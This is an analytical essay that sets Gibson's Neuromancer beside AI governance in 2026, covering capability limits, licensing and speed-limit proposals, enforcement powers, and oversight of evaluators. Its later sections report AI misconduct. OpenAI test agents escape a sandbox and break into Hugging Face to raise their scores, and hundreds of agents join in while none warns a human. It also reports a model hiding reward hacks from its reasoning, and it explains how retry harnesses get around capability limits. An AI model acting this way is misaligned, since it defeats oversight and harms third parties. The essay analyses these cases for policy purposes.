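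Suppose a model succeeds at a task one time in five, and the legal limit is one time in two. The model on its own is well within the limit. Suppose a harness then runs it ten times and keeps any attempt that works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the system succeeds about 89% of the time and exceeds the limit.

The trick works only if the harness can detect success. That is easy when the task is breaking into a computer, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, but much harder when checking an answer takes weeks in a laboratory. Each attempt also has to use few resources, because many may be needed. A model that succeeds one time in a thousand has only about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but a 63% chance in a thousand.

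Combining models can have a similar effect. If two models each solve half of a set of problems, and their failures are unrelated, they will solve 75% between them. If they fail on the same problems, the pair is no better than either model alone. Pesce's example is Fusion, a service from OpenRouter that combined Fable 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reportedly scored better than Fable 5 alone. But the government had just restricted Fable 5. The example therefore shows that a combination can beat its strongest member, but it does not show that two permitted models can match a restricted one, though Pesce says this seems likely.

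A regulator could test each model in the best harness available and leave a margin for better ones, though nobody knows how large the margin should be. It could approve finished systems instead of models, but then nearly every business that uses AI would need approval, and Pesce fears that the cost could exceed the savings. He also suggests that governments may discourage or ban techniques like Fusion. A ban would be close to Gibson's crime of augmentation and very hard to enforce, because a program that reruns a model until it succeeds can be a few lines long.

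### Whether making an AI smarter is an offence

The laws in New York, California and the EU require AI developers to assess risks, publish plans and report accidents, but none of them forbids anyone to make an AI as intelligent as they can.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and capability thresholds. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him as wanting "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license. The government could then block a model's release or an internal training run. Parekh describes this power as close to "a license to train" and thinks it is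 the most far-reaching idea in the essay and the one that got the least attention.

The speed limit is a waiting period before a much stronger model is allowed to help build its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself, though it may lengthen this. If new models came out every six months, a 90-day wait would take up about half the time a model could spend on the next one, and a 14-day wait about 8%. The real loss would be smaller, because older models could keep working during the wait.

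This is the nearest thing yet to a law against augmentation, but it's much milder than Gibson's. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, points out that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Under Anthropic's version, a new model can still do safety and security work during the wait. That exemption is sensible but awkward, because a method that makes a model easier to steer may also make it more useful. Evaluators would have to distinguish safety work from work that makes models more capable. Amodei wants them to have the same access as employees, and Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares them to bank examiners. They would see much more of an AI's work than Michèle saw of Wintermute's.

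On the same day, OpenAI published a proposal that is closer to the novel in one way, because it would put a ceiling on intelligence, as the "Turing heat" does. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman want shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would raise them only as safeguards prove effective. According to Parekh, they name no government role and no means of enforcement.

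Amodei runs one of the companies that his law would cover, which makes some people suspicious. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wants rules that suit itself. The law would spare smaller companies, so it seems poorly suited to shutting out competitors, although it could slow a rival that was about to overtake Anthropic. It is only a proposal for now, and Ranger is still right that no such crime exists. Less than two weeks before Amodei's essay, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what "pacing" AI would mean. Amodei has answered part of that complaint, but he has not written a bill.

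### Who can stop an AI

The EU has the clearest legal power. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. These powers cover only what companies offer in Europe, so a model withdrawn from the European market can keep running elsewhere.

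In the United States, testing before release is voluntary at the federal level. In *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad They Won't Show You What's In It*, Masnick (2026) reports that developers may submit a model up to 30 days before its release, under a framework that the White House doesn't plan to publish.

The June letter was much more forceful, and its style was close to that of Gibson's agents. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish it. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agencies reviewed the decision, and that the official in charge of export controls told Congress no such review was necessary. This is much like Roland's remark about creating flexibility where it is required. Anthropic answered that the government should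 be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus had little sympathy, writing that Anthropic "wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand" when it advertised Mythos as too dangerous to release widely.

The episode also bears on whether anybody can shut down an AI. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and by half past midnight Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone. Ranger, like Rucker, objected that there is "no one forehead to threaten", and Anthropic's models do run on many machines. But the government didn't have to find those machines, because one company controlled the only authorised copies and had a lot to lose by refusing.

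Governments could also intervene during training, which takes scarce chips and very large data centres. These are expensive, hard to hide and dependent on a few suppliers. The programmer Steve Yegge, whom Pesce quotes, expects governments to use this supply chain to control AI much as they control enriched uranium. Roberts had the same data centres in mind when he wrote about covert attacks. An agency that knew where they were could stop a training run without understanding the model.

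This answers Ranger only while a company keeps the weights private. Once it publishes them, anyone can download a copy, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. The owner of a copy can put it in a harness, or train it a little further to remove its safeguards. A recall order would bind the company that made the model but would not remove the copies people had downloaded. Theft has much the same result, and Amodei gives better protection of the weights as one reason for delaying Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks.

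Girnus mentions a precedent, the American attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, which mostly failed. Federal investigators pursued Phil Zimmermann, whose encryption program PGP had spread abroad over the internet, for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Karnow, who published his plan for a Turing Registry that year, was one of Zimmermann's lawyers. AI models are harder to spread than PGP was, because the largest need expensive machines to run at a useful speed, and a government could put pressure on the companies that rent those machines out. To restrict models small enough to fit on a phone, it would have to search people's phones.

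## What the story implies about enforcing limits on AI

The Turing Police lose because Gibson wrote it that way, so their defeat is very little evidence of how real enforcers would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Read the Sequences, 2007). A novelist has to choose one outcome and fill it with details, because "stories don't use probability distributions", while a forecaster can spread belief over many outcomes and admit to not knowing.

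Yudkowsky measures in bits how much evidence a prediction needs. A future as specific as the one in *The Matrix* might be a 100-bit proposition, about as likely in advance as calling a hundred coin tosses correctly. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so 98 bits would bring them to one to four, and a handful more would make the proposition nearly certain. Almost all the evidence is needed just to single out that future from the alternatives, and people who begin by asking whether AI will turn out like *The Matrix* have skipped that step. Asking whether the Turing Police would win skips it too, and turns the subject into a fight between detectives and one scheming machine. Yudkowsky admits that he has also treated fiction as real, once protesting that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel only seemed weak because the character had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character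 didn't exist.

A novel can still show how enforcement could fail. Gibson's agents arrest an accomplice inside a space station that their suspect controls. Anyone planning a raid on a data centre could likewise ask who operates the doors, though answering that requires facts about the data centre itself.

Ed Finn, who directs the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, argues that language models learn from stories about AI, and that these stories shape what AI becomes. Finn (2026) mentions in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* that Anthropic has trained some models on invented stories in which AI assistants give sound advice. *Neuromancer* is presumably in the training data of many models, so a model that behaved like Wintermute might be copying Gibson rather than proving him right. Finn's evidence is mostly that models readily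 play roles when users ask them to, which is very different from carrying out a twenty-year conspiracy like Wintermute's.

### Telling the owner from the machine

The Flatline has trouble telling Tessier-Ashpool's moves from Wintermute's because the owners are asleep. Real AI companies have owners who are awake and want their models to help build better ones. A law can hold the company responsible whether a person or a model had the idea.

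Finding out how much of the work the AI is doing is much harder. The most thorough attempt so far was made at Anthropic by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, until 29 October. They did about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

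METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions add, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI supplies the other 0.8. This is partial recursive self-improvement, with people still involved and no secret plot.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, where growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Readers can do little to narrow this range because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

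This is a respectable reason, because publishing a good account of how AI speeds up research could help rivals speed up theirs, which might itself contribute to augmentation. But it leaves the owner deciding what outsiders learn. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

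The difference matters because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena the full evidence. A subpoena would avoid the problem of publication, because legislators or examiners can read a document without giving it to competitors.

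Acceleration at one company is also weak evidence of acceleration at another. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, though AI had automated some parts. An agency would have to investigate each company separately, and the Finn's scrap of paper, with an owner and an address on it, would only identify which company to investigate.

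### Noticing in time

Turing began tracking Wintermute after noticing a side effect, the patents in Chiba. Several discoveries in 2026 were about as accidental. In April Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos had gained unauthorised access during an internal deployment. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company found out when the model emailed one of its researchers, who was having lunch in a park.

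The largest case became public on 16 July, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers and moved around inside them over a weekend. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its own AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm, and that it informed the police without knowing whose model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said the models were its own. They had been taking a cybersecurity test in what OpenAI thought was an isolated environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to get material that would improve their scores.

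Fortune's (2026) reporter thought of Hugging Face's later 23-page account as a "Sci-Fi novel". The story most resembles Gibson's in how long it had been building up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a message board that emerged among the company's test agents and came back after a wipe. According to OpenAI's technical report, the first unexpected communication occurred in May, and the agents caused an outage in early July. OpenAI therefore could have noticed unexpected behavior about two months before the attack.

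These agents, however, were far less careful than Wintermute and left an enormous record. Hugging Face recovered more than 17,000 logged events, and its own AI analysed them in hours. A person reading one every ten seconds would need about 47 hours. OpenAI's technical report says that the safeguards in the company's public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. But an OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default.

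Wintermute's twenty years of silence are particular to the plot, but real enforcers, like those in the novel, tend to learn of incidents from a victim or by luck. Better monitoring can fix much of this, though it's hard to say how much, because incidents with no visible side effects go uncounted. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) cite a report that the companies are looking into tens of thousands of incidents. They also point out that the harm happened before release, when most safety rules don't yet apply.

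OpenAI did not have to tell anyone about the incident either. Booth explains that the state laws requiring companies to report critical incidents apply only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, says that the version the legislature first passed would have covered this incident.

The incident also raises the Flatline's question about who is making the moves. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says of the agent, "It's not gone rogue." He thinks it did what OpenAI had asked, by cheating. Nobody at OpenAI wanted an attack on Hugging Face, but the goal, the computers and the lack of supervision were all OpenAI's, which ought to be enough to hold the company responsible for most legal purposes.

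### Whether policing teaches concealment

Land's claim that the police make the AI cunning is harder to test, but a mistake at Google came close to testing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting how the grader awards points instead of doing the task.

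Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

These figures are worse together than separately. Suppose the model began with 100 hacks, about 11 of them silent. If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of hacks, it ended with 126, about 46 of them silent. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the penalty by the model's vocabulary would have thought it worked very well.

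In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before, so penalizing the reasoning was probably what made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. The run was small and was not used to train any model that Google released.

A training penalty works quite differently from a law, although this result seems to fit Land's account. The penalty changes the model's weights directly, making the model less likely to produce the penalised text again. This doesn't depend on the model knowing about the penalty, fearing it or wanting anything. A law deters people by letting them foresee the punishment, and Land's AI likewise knows about the police and plans around them. Training also applies its penalty repeatedly, whereas a court may see a defendant only once.

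Misleading reasoning isn't always a response to punishment either. Conmy (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models, with no punishment involved, whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. They did this at rates of up to 13%, though the best model tested did so only 0.04% of the time.

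Deliberate concealment also takes skill, which most models seemed to lack as of March 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning revealed. Cheng found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was an uncomfortable exception, with much better control than the others. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet.

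The analogy with law works better for companies than for models. Google penalised evidence of shortcuts, and that evidence dwindled while the shortcuts became more common. A regulator who fines companies for the incidents they report, and seldom finds the ones they don't, should expect the same result. The danger depends on what the regulator chooses to punish. Google says it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and a regulator can likewise be lenient when companies disclose incidents and punish concealment. Land's police can't make that choice because in "Meltdown" they are hostile by definition.

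### Rival states

In *Neuromancer*, the treaties are already in place and no government shelters Wintermute, so the novel doesn't support the argument that rivalry between countries must defeat any common rule. Land makes that argument, and people who study real politics make it more soberly.

In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) notes that the world has never banned a technology before someone built it. Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons came only after decades of competition, and they let the existing powers keep their bombs. He argues that no nation would make itself poorer by giving up AI, because a country that slows its growth to avoid a future collapse risks domination by another country today.

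MacCarthy and Beier see the same structure between companies and call it a prisoner's dilemma. In an invented example, two countries score 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Racing earns a country one more point whatever the other does, so both race and score 2 each instead of 3.

Inspections can change this. If inspectors catch a racing country with probability *p*, and it loses *F* points when caught, then holding back is better whenever *p* × *F* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 5 points, inspectors need to catch only a little over one racer in five, and large training runs are hard to hide.

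Racing alone may also be less attractive than the standard story assumes, because a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Suppose that risk cuts the lone racer's score from 4 to 2.5. Each country then prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same, so the problem becomes one of trust. That trust is fragile if losing would be very bad, and MacCarthy and Beier mention the fear of a "permanent and decisive loss". If a country that held back alone scored minus 100 instead of 1, it would race even if it saw only a 0.5% chance that the other side was cheating.

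An agreement therefore needs good inspection and some way to make falling behind survivable. It doesn't have to be a ban, so the lack of precedent for a ban is a weak objection. The nuclear treaties that Butterick cited were partial, late and unfair, but they have still been worth having.

Rivalry is a real obstacle that Gibson left out, but Butterick thinks a more immediate one is domestic. American law already prohibits malicious software, he writes, but federal authorities won't charge AI companies under it, even though no foreign power is stopping them.

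### Who checks the enforcers

In Case's hotel room, three agents act as investigators, prosecutors and prospective executioners within a few minutes, with no sign of a superior who might object. An unsigned blog post, *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, discusses who would monitor a real Turing Police. It lists the difficulties, including abuses of power and attacks on the agency's computers, but gives no answer.

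Part of an answer is to separate investigation from enforcement. Butterick describes how, in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules while a separate board investigates crashes, partly so that the regulator doesn't have to judge its own performance. He adds that the investigators would achieve little without a regulator to act on their findings. For AI, several countries could share the investigating, which would make it harder for any one of them to use safety as an excuse to hold back a rival's companies.

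In the novel, the police have power over the people they investigate, but at present the company under review has power over its reviewers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. To Anthropic's credit, it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed no conclusions, but they still needed its permission to publish.

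If people can't keep up with the machines, AI systems might do the policing. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) argues that criminologists should study AI agents as participants in society and not just as tools, and asks how interactions between machines will affect policing. He distinguishes deviant behaviour, which departs from expectations, from unlawful behaviour, which breaks a rule, and from crime. This distinction is useful for an AI system that polices others. The message board in May was deviant, and an alert then might have prevented the break-in in July.

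Hugging Face's experience is encouraging, since its AI caught the intruder and then reconstructed what had happened. But the commercial models it first tried refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. An AI police force would need an exemption from rules that bind other AIs, and somebody would have to make sure the exemption wasn't misused.

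The agents' behavior in the incident is much less encouraging. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer, uses METR's data on 1,206 of OpenAI's agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. At least twenty considered whether to join in. Three considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

Nobody had assigned these agents to report on one another, so their silence isn't a fair test of AI police, but it shows that having many agents doesn't ensure that any will raise the alarm. If each of the 1,206 agents had independently had a 1% chance of raising it, the chance of complete silence would have been less than one in 100,000. Either the chance was far below 1%, or the agents' decisions weren't independent, as one would expect from copies of a couple of models reading the same messages. A thousand agents that make the same decisions provide little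 more protection than one. An AI police force would need models from different developers, trained separately and with no private channel between them, and a person to read their reports.
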